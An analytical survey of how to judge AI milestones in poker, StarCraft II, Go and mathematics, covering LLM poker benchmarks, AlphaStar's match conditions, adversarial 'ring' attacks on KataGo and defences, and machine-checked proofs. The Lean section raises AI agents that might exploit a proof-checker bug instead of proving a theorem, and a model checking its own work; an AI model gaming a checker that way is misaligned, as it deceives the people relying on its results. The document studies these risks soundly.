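*GTO Wizard Benchmark* tests models at two-player no-limit hold'em against an opponent of known strength, GTO Wizard AI, the program that had beaten Slumbot. Testing fourteen of the models in its results, at 5,000 hands each, cost the company about $5,200. Both sides started every hand with 200 big blinds. The models received a text description of the game and had no calculators or other tools. The company used AIVAT to adjust the results for luck.

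The table gives some of the results in big blinds per 100 hands. The last column shows each model's gap to the leader divided by the standard error of that gap, which is the square root of the sum of the two models' squared standard errors.

| Player | Luck-adjusted result | Standard error | Chips won or lost | Standard errors behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −16.0 | 3.0 | −26.3 | – |
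| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | −17.8 | 3.7 | +29.1 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.3, high reasoning | −18.2 | 3.9 | −22.2 | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | 4.4 | +20.9 | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −22.3 | 5.1 | −12.5 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.1 | 3.9 | −44.7 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 | 2.3 | −30.4 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | −57.5 | 6.9 | −54.9 | 5.5 |
| Folding every hand | −64.6 | 1.7 | −63.1 | 13.9 |
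| GPT-4 | −136.2 | 13.1 | −173.1 | 8.9 |

The results are too close to rank the top five models. If the 1.8 gap between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 is real, each would have to play about 142,000 hands to show it at two standard errors, which would cost about $84,000 at the prices the company paid. GPT-5.3 is clearly ahead of both Gemini models, but Claude Opus 4.5 isn't, so fifth and sixth place aren't clearly separated either. Grok 4, at −60.0 with a standard error of 7.7, can't be distinguished from a player who folds every hand.

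The large differences are reliable. GPT-4 lost much more than it would have by folding every hand. GPT-5.3, released less than three years later, lost about an eighth as much as GPT-4. Turning off GPT-5.4's reasoning more than tripled its losses.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both finished with more chips than they started with. Without the luck adjustment, GPT-5.4 would have appeared to beat the strongest program available by 29 big blinds per 100 hands.

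The margins in the paper's main results are also not directly comparable. The appendix shows that the margin of 3 for GPT-5.3 is one standard error, while the margin of 8.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 is about two. The caption describes both as standard deviations. A reader who compared them directly would think Claude's result was about twice as uncertain as it is.

Some academic tests are much too short. *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026) reports results for nine models that each played 100 hands against Slumbot. GPT-5-mini won 2.4 big blinds per hand, 12 times GTO Wizard AI's rate against the same opponent, while the larger GPT-5 lost 0.7. The standard deviation, estimated from Claudico's match with equally deep stacks, is about 140 big blinds per 100 hands. The standard error over 100 hands is therefore 1.4 big blinds per hand, too large to show which of the two models is better. Qwen3-4B,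 a small model, won 1.5 big blinds per hand, although the researchers couldn't read its answer in 79 of 258 decisions and had it check or call instead.

Other tests avoid luck by asking models what they would do in set situations instead of having them play hands. *PokerBench* uses 11,000 such situations. This is quick and repeatable, but an equilibrium strategy often mixes several actions in the same situation. A model that always bets where it should bet half the time may get every such question right and still be predictable. In *Game-theoretic reasoning scales in general and with test-time compute*, weyxie criticised a benchmark that checks only whether the model's choice is part of an equilibrium strategy, and proposed also measuring how much a best response would win against the model.

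*GTO Wizard Benchmark* has a milder form of the same weakness. GTO Wizard AI doesn't adjust to its opponents, so it doesn't exploit predictable play. GPT-5.3 re-raised before the first shared cards only with its very best hands, which a good professional would soon notice. GPT-5.3 also confused suited with unsuited cards in about 2% of its hands.

### How the models compare with people

The benchmark's results don't include any human players, but the match with Libratus gives a rough comparison. Playing with equally deep stacks, four specialists lost to Libratus by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of about 4. GPT-5.3 lost to GTO Wizard AI by 16.0. If GTO Wizard AI is at least as strong as Libratus, the best models of early 2026 were already losing to a near-equilibrium program at about the same rate as top humans had.

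That doesn't mean they are as good as top humans. The two programs never played each other, and a person would have more chance to exploit a model's habits than GTO Wizard AI did. Still, the result is surprisingly good for a system not built for poker, and much better than in Silver's test a year earlier.

GTO Wizard's *AI Poker Leaderboard* says of the major language models tested that "none have won". Newer models may well do better. General models improved quickly in 2026 at Slay the Spire, a single-player card game that also involves luck. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports that in a few months they went from barely winning to winning over 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. But that game has no human opponent who bluffs, so it's a poor guide to exactly how much they have improved at poker.

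### Models that use or write poker software

Poker software can help a model in several ways, and it isn't obvious how much credit the model should then receive. In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) gave general models a set of rules written by experienced players. Before each decision, an ordinary program identifies the situation, selects the relevant advice and removes actions that the experts consider unreasonable, leaving the model to choose from the rest. For example, the program sets a limit on how much betting each type of hand can justify, and lowers the limit after every bet.

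Li and colleagues tested this by having each model play at least 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI, again with AIVAT. The table gives their results, converted to big blinds per 100 hands, with standard errors in brackets.

| Model | Alone | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 (2.5) | −5.7 (2.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 (4.4) | −8.0 (2.9) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 (2.8) | −8.7 (6.4) |
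| No language model | – | −13.2 (1.9) |

The last row shows a simple program that always took the first action the rules allowed, and it did as well as GPT-5.5 alone. Li and colleagues concluded that the combination beats either part, but their data clearly support this only for GPT-5.5, which with the rules beat the rules alone by 2.6 standard errors. The figures for the two Claude models are 1.5 and 0.7, so the rules may account for most of their results.

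The paper's title claims "expert-level" play. No experts took part, and GPT-5.5 with the rules still lost by nearly three standard errors. The claim is still plausible, given how the specialists did against Libratus. For the poker milestone, the whole system counts, including the rules. For a list that tracks general capability, −13.2 is the fairer figure, because somebody would have to write new rules for each game.

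A model can also use a solver, a program that computes an approximate equilibrium strategy, to choose its actions. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) first had models play limit hold'em and a much smaller game, Leduc hold'em, against programs trained for those games. The models lost, and Lin and colleagues found that the models sometimes reasoned correctly but then chose actions that didn't match their reasoning. Their remedy, ToolPoker, gets its actions from an external solver.

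Silver thought that letting a language model call a solver was cheating if language models are supposed to reach general AI alone, but not if general AI will be a collection of techniques that work together. The poker milestone's wording doesn't mention tools, so a model that calls a solver would count. But it would add almost nothing to the case for the milestone, since the solver could already play that well without the model.

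If a milestone list is meant to measure general abilities, the judge should ask whether the model wrote the poker solver it used. Writing a solver shows much more than calling someone else's, because a model that can write one could presumably do the same for other games. Calling an existing solver shows that the model can recognise a poker question and pass it on, which is useful but has little to do with poker. A model that writes a solver may partly be recalling published code, but human programmers also work from published methods.

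Under World Series rules, professionals can study with solvers between tournaments but can't consult them at the table. By analogy, a model could train on a solver's output beforehand and then play unaided. *SpinGPT* (2025) describes a language model fine-tuned, or given extra training, on poker. Wizwand's *Heads-up No-Limit Hold'em Poker on Slumbot benchmark agent*, a table of collected results, lists it as beating Slumbot by 13.4 big blinds per 100 hands over 30,000 hands, with a 95% margin of 12.9. That is just enough to suggest that it was the better player. For a general list, the extra training makes it a poker program unless the same model can still do the other tasks.

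Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, tested whether models can write poker programs. Each model wrote a program and improved it over five stages, and the programs then competed at six-player tables. Claude 4 Sonnet's program came first when results were averaged over several trials. The programs played only one another, so the result doesn't show whether any of them could beat Slumbot or a professional. Newer models can probably write much stronger programs. Tom's Hardware's *AI enthusiast builds GPT-6 Astra-powered bot to take on Balatro's Gold Stake* reports that, in September 2026, a bot that combined GPT-6 Astra with Python tools for the calculations repeatedly beat the hardest difficulty of Balatro, a single-player game based on poker hands. The method for computing Pluribus's blueprint is public and cheap to run, so a good test would be to give a current model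 a server and a week to write a program, then have that program play GTO Wizard AI.

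## StarCraft II and Go: conditions of play and hidden weaknesses

Luck matters much less in StarCraft II and Go than in poker, so a judge needs far fewer games to tell which side is stronger. But a program may see more of the game or act faster than its opponent. It may also have a weakness that none of its opponents knew to look for.

### AlphaStar's first matches

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings, all in real time. The screen shows only part of the map, and enemy units stay hidden until a player's own units come near. Each player picks one of three races (Protoss, Terran or Zerg), which have different units and need different strategies. The 2016 milestone was to beat the best human players at least half the time, "given a video of the screen".

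In December 2018, DeepMind's program AlphaStar played two professionals, Dario Wünsch (known as TLO) and Grzegorz Komincz (known as MaNa). It won all five games against each of them, according to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019). A program only as good as MaNa would win five in a row against him about 3% of the time, so the result is good evidence that AlphaStar was better than MaNa under the conditions of the match.

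But those conditions were narrow. Every game was Protoss against Protoss on the same map, although TLO normally played Zerg. DeepMind ranked MaNa among the ten strongest Protoss players, but he was somewhat below the best in the world. DeepMind also drew its agents from a pool without replacement, so MaNa apparently faced a different one in each game and couldn't use what he had learned in the previous game.

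Critics objected mainly to what AlphaStar could see. The program received a list of all the visible units on the map and their properties, as if zoomed out, while its opponents had to keep moving the camera. Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, acknowledged in an online discussion that the team had relaxed the agent's view "a bit", mostly to save computation. DeepMind then trained a version that had to move a camera, and MaNa beat it in a live exhibition game. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* pointed out that AlphaStar lost as soon as it had to play without one of its superhuman advantages.

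One game is weak evidence for that, especially as the camera version had trained for only seven days. A later experiment suggests the camera did matter somewhat. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) compared agents that had only learned to imitate human games. Against the strongest built-in opponent tested, the agent without a camera won 96% of the time and the agent with one won 87%.

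The other objection was to AlphaStar's speed. DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. Five days later it added that TLO's way of using the keyboard had inflated his figure, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's. An average can hide such bursts. A player who makes 200 actions a minute for 55 seconds and 1,500 a minute during a five-second battle averages only about 308.

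### The 2019 ladder result

DeepMind changed the conditions before testing AlphaStar again. In a second announcement, also called *AlphaStar* (2019), it described a camera view, a limit of 22 actions in any five seconds, and agents for all three races. TLO helped set the limits and judged them fair, though he had joined the project by then and co-authored the resulting paper.

The new limit probably removed most of the speed advantage. Playing Terran, AlphaStar averaged 183 effective actions a minute and peaked at 571, while the human players averaged 174 and peaked at 873. In a smaller experiment, Vinyals and colleagues found that halving the limit hardly affected an agent's strength and that removing it made the agent weaker. They suggested that an agent without a limit spends its training perfecting its control of units and learns fewer strategies. TLO had similarly told Rock Paper Shotgun,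 in *We spoke to Google about their AI*, that the earlier agents often relied on one type of unit and one perfectly executed attack.

The final AlphaStar agents played 30 games with each race on Battle.net, the game's official online service, under anonymous accounts. Battle.net matched them with players who had agreed to take part. AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server, which put it in Grandmaster, the top league.

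Judging by the ratings, that is further from the best in the world than it sounds. Under Blizzard's rating model, a player's chance of winning is Φ(*d*/568), where *d* is the player's rating minus the opponent's and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The last two columns below apply this formula to TLO, whose rating was 6,336, and to a player rated 7,000, around the top of the ladder at the time.

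| AlphaStar's race | Games won | Rating | European players rated higher | Expected wins against TLO | Expected wins against a 7,000 player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 of 30 | 6,275 | about 60 | 46% | 10% |
| Terran | 18 of 30 | 6,048 | about 130 | 31% | 5% |
| Zerg | 18 of 30 | 5,835 | about 220 | 19% | 2% |

Thirty games leave each rating uncertain by roughly 140 points. But even if the Protoss rating were 300 points too low, AlphaStar would win only about 23% of its games against a player rated 7,000.

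### Was the StarCraft milestone met?

Levermore scored StarCraft as unmet in 2023, which is right on a strict reading. AlphaStar won well under half its ladder games against the best players, and it never worked from video. The later version, which had a camera, still received lists of units, including those outside the camera's view, though some details of the enemy units there were removed. A person watching the screen would have to find and identify those units, and would often miss some.

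There is a case for counting the milestone as met, or at least feasible. The 2016 wording sets no limit on speed, so the version that beat MaNa 5–0 can't be ruled out for acting too fast. Its only clear failing is that it didn't read the screen. DeepMind estimated that its camera version was almost as strong, with a rating above 7,000. Programs had already learned to play Atari games from screen pixels before the survey. One of the best-resourced labs might well have been able to add that ability to AlphaStar within a year, which is all that "feasible" requires.

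The weak point in this argument is the 7,000 rating, which came from DeepMind's internal leaderboard. When AlphaStar played a wide range of people under stricter conditions, it scored between 5,835 and 6,275 after three times as much training. DeepMind also had good reason to continue until AlphaStar beat the world's best players, as it had done in Go, but it published its results when AlphaStar was at Grandmaster level. That doesn't show that DeepMind tried and failed, but it suggests that beating the best players was harder than it looked from the 10–0 score.

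The milestone was probably not feasible in 2019 but probably is now. AI agents routinely operate ordinary software by looking at the screen, although StarCraft gives them much less time for each action. AlphaStar's results aren't enough for a judge who needs an achievement that has been made public. Meeting that standard would take a series of games between a program that receives only the video and several of the world's best players.

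### Go with a human's amount of practice

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's leading players, 4–1 in March 2016, two months before the survey began.

The survey team therefore added the condition that a program had to defeat the best players after "training only on as many games as the best Go players have played". AI Impacts told respondents that AlphaGo had probably played about a hundred million games against itself, and Lee probably about 50,000 in his life. By these estimates, AlphaGo had practised about 2,000 times as much as the milestone allowed, so its victory didn't count.

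Respondents disagreed widely about how hard the new condition was. When they were given probabilities and asked for years, the median answer was a 50% chance within eight and a half years. When they were given years and asked for probabilities, it was a 10% chance within ten years.

Later programs needed less computation to become strong, but the best-known ones don't meet the condition either. KataGo, a free program that many professionals use for study, overtook two earlier superhuman programs after the equivalent of 513 days of training on a single graphics processor. Its newer networks have trained for more than 15,000 such days, almost entirely by playing against themselves, which is far more practice than any person gets.

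A match can't settle this milestone because it doesn't show how the winner learned. A judge would need the training records and would then have to decide what counts as a game. Strong human players study thousands of other people's games and imagine many continuations they never play. A program might play only 50,000 full games but explore millions of variations of each during training. It is unclear from the wording whether that is allowed, and a forecaster who wanted to reuse the milestone should clarify this first.

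### The attacks on KataGo

AlphaGo's one loss to Lee was an early sign that a very strong Go program can fail badly. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) recounts that AlphaGo had not anticipated Lee's 78th move in the fourth game and made a serious mistake after it. A few years later, researchers learned how to cause such mistakes on purpose.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query that copy's network for its move in any position. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

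The first attack exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to end the game too soon. It worked only when KataGo looked ahead very little or not at all, and a simple rule about when KataGo could pass stopped it completely. Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the repaired program, and it exposed a much deeper problem.

The new attacker lets KataGo build a large ring of stones around a small group, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo fails to detect the danger and usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the whole ring.

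KataGo is much stronger than any human when it examines 4,096 positions per move, but the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it at that setting. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it examined ten million positions per move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer. The attacker's training took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's. The attacker is otherwise a terrible Go player and loses to human amateurs.

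People can use the same plan. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur and the research team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then played without computer help. On a public Go server, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by someone outside the team. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the ring to beat several more leading programs.

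### Attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning. But after more training against the improved KataGo, the attacker won 47% of games using a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. In one, they trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds, so the defender faced many versions of the attack. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, a design that can more easily relate distant parts of the board. The table shows how often newly trained attackers beat each program.

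| Defended program | Attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Tricks it into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the last round's attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
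| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped. Attackers generally needed more training than before, and the separately trained attacker in the fifth row won only 4% of games when the defender examined 4,096 positions. Defending against any one fixed attack also took little compute. But none of the three programs could cope with a new attacker, and most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. Tseng and colleagues note that a person who has seen one ring has little trouble defending against the others.

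### How a champion can lose to a simple plan

Programs like KataGo learn mainly by playing themselves, and this training corrects the mistakes that lose games. If a program misjudges rings, its opponent, a copy of itself, misjudges them too and doesn't attack them. The mistake then doesn't lose games, so training doesn't correct it. Tseng and colleagues consider this the most likely explanation, because changing the type of network didn't remove the weakness.

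Looking further ahead helps less than one might expect because KataGo uses the same network to select which moves to explore and to evaluate the positions they lead to. If the network rates a ring as safe, the search rarely explores the moves that capture it.

Matches against champions don't reveal the problem either, since champions try to play good Go, which seldom leads to these positions. If a dangerous ring appeared in one ordinary game out of 10,000, a 100-game match would have a 99% chance of passing without one. But an opponent who knows about the weakness can try to create a ring in every game.

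Playing strength doesn't always follow a single scale. KataGo beats professionals, the attacker beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the attacker. Poker programs could also beat their opponents and still be exploitable, but only a tester with access to the program's strategy could expose the full extent of the weakness, whereas in Go a person can memorise the plan for exploiting KataGo.

### Two questions for a judge

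Judges should ask what a program saw, how fast it could act and whether either side had a head start. Pelrine defeated KataGo years before PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reported in September 2026 that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, was the first human to do so. Shin began each game with a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and couldn't think during his turns.

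Shin lost the first game heavily and won the next two. At the start of the deciding game, his estimated chance of winning was 99%, according to 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). Such estimates normally assume that both sides play equally well from then on. If Shin had been KataGo's equal, he would therefore have had only about a 3% chance of losing at least one of the three games. His victory is impressive, but the match suggests that KataGo is still much stronger in ordinary play. Shin needed two extra stones to win two games out of three, whereas Pelrine, a far weaker player, could give KataGo nine extra stones and still win.

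It also matters whether opponents had time to look for weaknesses, and AlphaStar's opponents on Battle.net had almost none. Vinyals and colleagues hid its identity to measure its strength in normal play, and stopped an earlier round of testing when the accounts were no longer anonymous. They acknowledged that this testing didn't directly measure how well AlphaStar would hold up against people who played it repeatedly. They had trained special opponents to find its flaws, which should have made it harder to exploit than a program that only played itself. Even so, MaNa said after the changes that he could "still spot some of the system's weaknesses".

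Years of ordinary use may not reveal a program's weaknesses. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for about three years before Wang and colleagues published their attack, and as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited the ring. A program found it through a deliberate search, with unlimited access to a copy of KataGo. A judge should therefore give more weight to a failed attempt to break a program than to years of ordinary use.

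How much a hidden weakness matters depends on the milestone. AlphaGo's win over Lee stands whatever weaknesses are found later. But a claim that a program can beat the best players at least half the time also covers future games, and it may stop being true once those players learn to exploit a weakness. A judge could ask for an ordinary match, then a rematch after the humans have had several months with a copy of the program and help from an automated attacker. KataGo would easily win the ordinary match, but on the evidence up to mid-2024, it could well lose the rematch.

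## Mathematics contests and publishable theorems

A mathematical proof is either right or wrong, and no opponent can later find a way to beat a correct one. Mathematics milestones that only require a machine to solve a problem are therefore easier to judge than milestones in poker or Go. Those that also specify how the machine must solve it are harder to judge.

The 2016 survey had two mathematics items. The first was to perform as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, an annual undergraduate exam of twelve problems. The second was to "routinely and autonomously prove mathematical theorems" that the top journals of the day would publish, "including generating the theorems to prove". Grace and colleagues combined the respondents' forecasts and found a 50% chance of AI achieving the Putnam item within 33.8 years (about 2050) and the theorem item within 43.4 years (late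 2059), the latest date for any of the 32 tasks. Respondents asked for the probability of AI achieving the theorem item within ten years gave a median of 5%.

In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues also asked when AI would solve a long-standing open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The forecast was 27 years, or about 2050. In September 2026, less than three years after the survey, OpenAI solved one of them, the Navier-Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, with the company's model Claude. The milestone, as worded, has clearly been met.

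### Olympiad results and the forecasts

At the International Mathematical Olympiad, school pupils write full proofs for six problems worth seven points each. Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 in 2025, enough for a gold medal. The Olympiad's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's solutions, while OpenAI had three former medallists grade its solutions.

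ABC Color's *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026) reports that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (also called RedNote), announced perfect scores on the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026. Huawei's system took part at the organisers' invitation during the two days of the contest. 中华网's *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* (2026) quotes the Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, as congratulating the company on "a perfect score of 42 points". *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛* (钟, 2026) reports that Huawei built the system for the contest and that it could use outside tools for algebra and geometry. As with Pluribus, this makes the result less informative about general AI.

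Most forecasters had expected this much later. By early 2022, two well-known writers on AI risk had publicly compared their odds of an AI system winning Olympiad gold by 2025. Paul Christiano, who expected fairly smooth progress, said 8%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected sudden jumps, said at least 16%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median forecast was 2.3% among superforecasters (people who had done very well in earlier forecasting contests) and 8.6% among subject experts. By Bayes' rule, the gold-level scores of 2025 favour Yudkowsky's forecast over Christiano's by at least two to one and over the superforecasters' by about seven to one. This is modest evidence about who forecasts better, because it comes from a single event.

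The proof of the Riemann hypothesis surprised people even more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s as recently as July, and around 2035 just before Alpöge announced his. He adds that many of them update their forecasts only occasionally, so they probably expected a proof somewhat earlier than those dates. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

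### Why one contest tells us more than one tournament

A poker player can win the Main Event with ordinary play and very good cards, but no one writes six correct proofs by luck, because every step of each proof has to be valid.

Suppose one system can solve 90% of Olympiad problems and another can solve 50%. If we treat the problems as independent, the first solves all six problems 53% of the time (0.9⁶) and the second 1.6% of the time (0.5⁶). A perfect score multiplies the odds that a system is the better one by about 34. In the earlier poker example, winning the Main Event multiplied the odds by only ten.

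With only six problems, a system that solves 61% of such problems would still get a perfect score about one time in 20. The choice of problems matters too. A score of 35 equals five complete solutions, so one easier problem in 2025 might have brought the perfect scores forward by a year. And since no score can be higher than perfect, the 2026 results can't show which of the two companies had the stronger system.

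Leaked answers are a bigger worry than luck. Olympiad and Putnam problems are new on the day, but solutions appear online within hours. If a lab tests its model a week later, the model may have found the answers on the web or seen them in training. Old Putnam papers are even less reliable as tests, since textbooks and websites have discussed them for decades. The best safeguard is to freeze the system before the contest and collect its answers while the contest is under way. Huawei's entry apparently came close to doing this.

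Time limits also restrict people more than machines. A lab that runs 10,000 copies of a model for one Olympiad session of four and a half hours gets about five years of computer work. The Putnam item doesn't limit cost, so a judge should accept such a result, but it would be much weaker evidence that machines can replace mathematicians at a reasonable price.

With that many copies, somebody or something has to choose which answer to submit. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of success. There is then a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds, but the failed attempts may look just as convincing. If a mathematician picks out the correct proof, the mathematician has done an important part of the work. If the system picks it out by itself, the failed attempts matter no more than a student's crossed-out pages. A judge needs to know which happened and can't tell from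 the marks alone. Dolinar's statement, for example, covers Huawei's solutions but not how much computing the company used or what its staff did.

The choice of grader matters for incomplete proofs, where graders have to decide how many points to deduct for a gap. Graders chosen by a lab may be too generous without meaning to be. This is a fairly minor problem if the lab publishes the solutions, because any good mathematician can then check them.

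Even allowing for these doubts, the 2016 forecast for the Putnam was too late. Putnam problems use university mathematics, so an Olympiad score doesn't settle the item directly. But the survey described the Putnam as a contest "whose questions have known solutions", and by the autumn of 2026 AI systems were solving problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. One of the best-resourced labs could surely have matched the top undergraduates by then, and probably in 2025, about 25 years ahead of the forecast. A judge who follows the stricter wording, "achieved and made public", should look for a result on new Putnam problems, completed within the students' time limit and marked independently.

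### What a machine-checked proof settles

Research mathematics has no official marking scheme. Referees can take months to check a single paper, and on 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers at once. Judges therefore increasingly rely on formal proofs. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs, and its kernel, a small program, checks every step.

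Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a certain function equals zero, which governs how regularly the prime numbers are spread. The next day, the communities for Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The certificate rests on four checks from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog.

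The first is whether the formal statement means what people think it means. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is a whole number of 3 or more. The lines look right and Lean accepts them as a statement, but the statement is false because Lean counts zero among the natural numbers, so *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 is a counterexample. The kernel would at least reject any proof of it. A more dangerous mistake is a statement that is true but much easier to prove than the intended theorem, because a proof of it would pass.

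This check is unusually strong for the Riemann hypothesis, because people wrote the formal statement well before the proof existed, and experts had vetted it for Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that included this work. The check is weaker for other results, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification, but stating the theorem takes about 5,600 lines of definitions, in a library that AI wrote. According to the Xena post, its writer had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the crucial definitions carefully, and the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

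The second check, whether the code compiles, can take a lot of computing power. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory, and he made no claims about the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof and got the same output.

The third is whether the code proves the theorem that its makers announced. Xena counted about 290 OpenAI papers that came with Lean code, and in around 38 of them the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never said otherwise, but a judge who read only "comes with Lean code" would have overestimated what the machine had checked. For the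 Riemann hypothesis, volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

The last check is whether the kernel itself is sound. This was a real worry by the summer of 2026, because AI agents had become very good at finding bugs, including in Lean's kernel. An agent told to produce a proof might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has never seen an agent try this unless asked to. He nevertheless developed a new checker, con-leche, with a mathematical proof that it can't accept a false theorem if ordinary set theory is consistent. A fault in the software that runs con-leche could still undermine it, so he also produced a second version in another programming language, as de Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*.

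Claude wrote con-leche under Breitner's supervision, so if con-leche had been the only checker, there would be a serious objection that Claude was marking its own work. But Lean's official kernel also accepted the Riemann proof, as did several checkers that outside contributors had written in different languages. All of them would need compatible bugs for the proof to be wrong. That is a higher standard than almost any published theorem has met, and there is no reasonable doubt that the Riemann hypothesis is true.

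However, a formal proof doesn't necessarily help people understand why a theorem is true. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that no human has read the Riemann proof from beginning to end, and quotes Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge released no ordinary paper because the prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The 2016 theorem item depends on who had the ideas, how many attempts failed, and whether the theorem is interesting, and the Lean files can't show any of these.

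### How much people contributed

By Alpöge's own account, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, Claude did most of the proof but didn't do it autonomously. Alpöge had the two of them work on combining two ideas that had succeeded in a simpler setting, and he identified the corresponding setting for the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me", and its suggestions amazed him dozens of times. The timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI published a related result, to 16 November. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, sums up Alpöge's part as "judicious and patient prompting" of an unreleased model. That may slightly understate his contribution, since few people could have chosen the right simpler setting.

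Two other results are better evidence of autonomy. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time in the worst case. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026 with a machine-checked Lean proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The simpler proofs are a valuable second check, because people who can shorten an argument have presumably understood it. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and stated that an internal Claude model had found the central algorithm without human input.

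The invariant subspace problem asks whether every operator of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of the space into itself. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, with a counterexample. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, a post on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026), reports that an internal model found the argument, the company's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed the proof checkers. The paper is short enough for a specialist to read in an afternoon, so people don't have to rely on the proof checkers alone.

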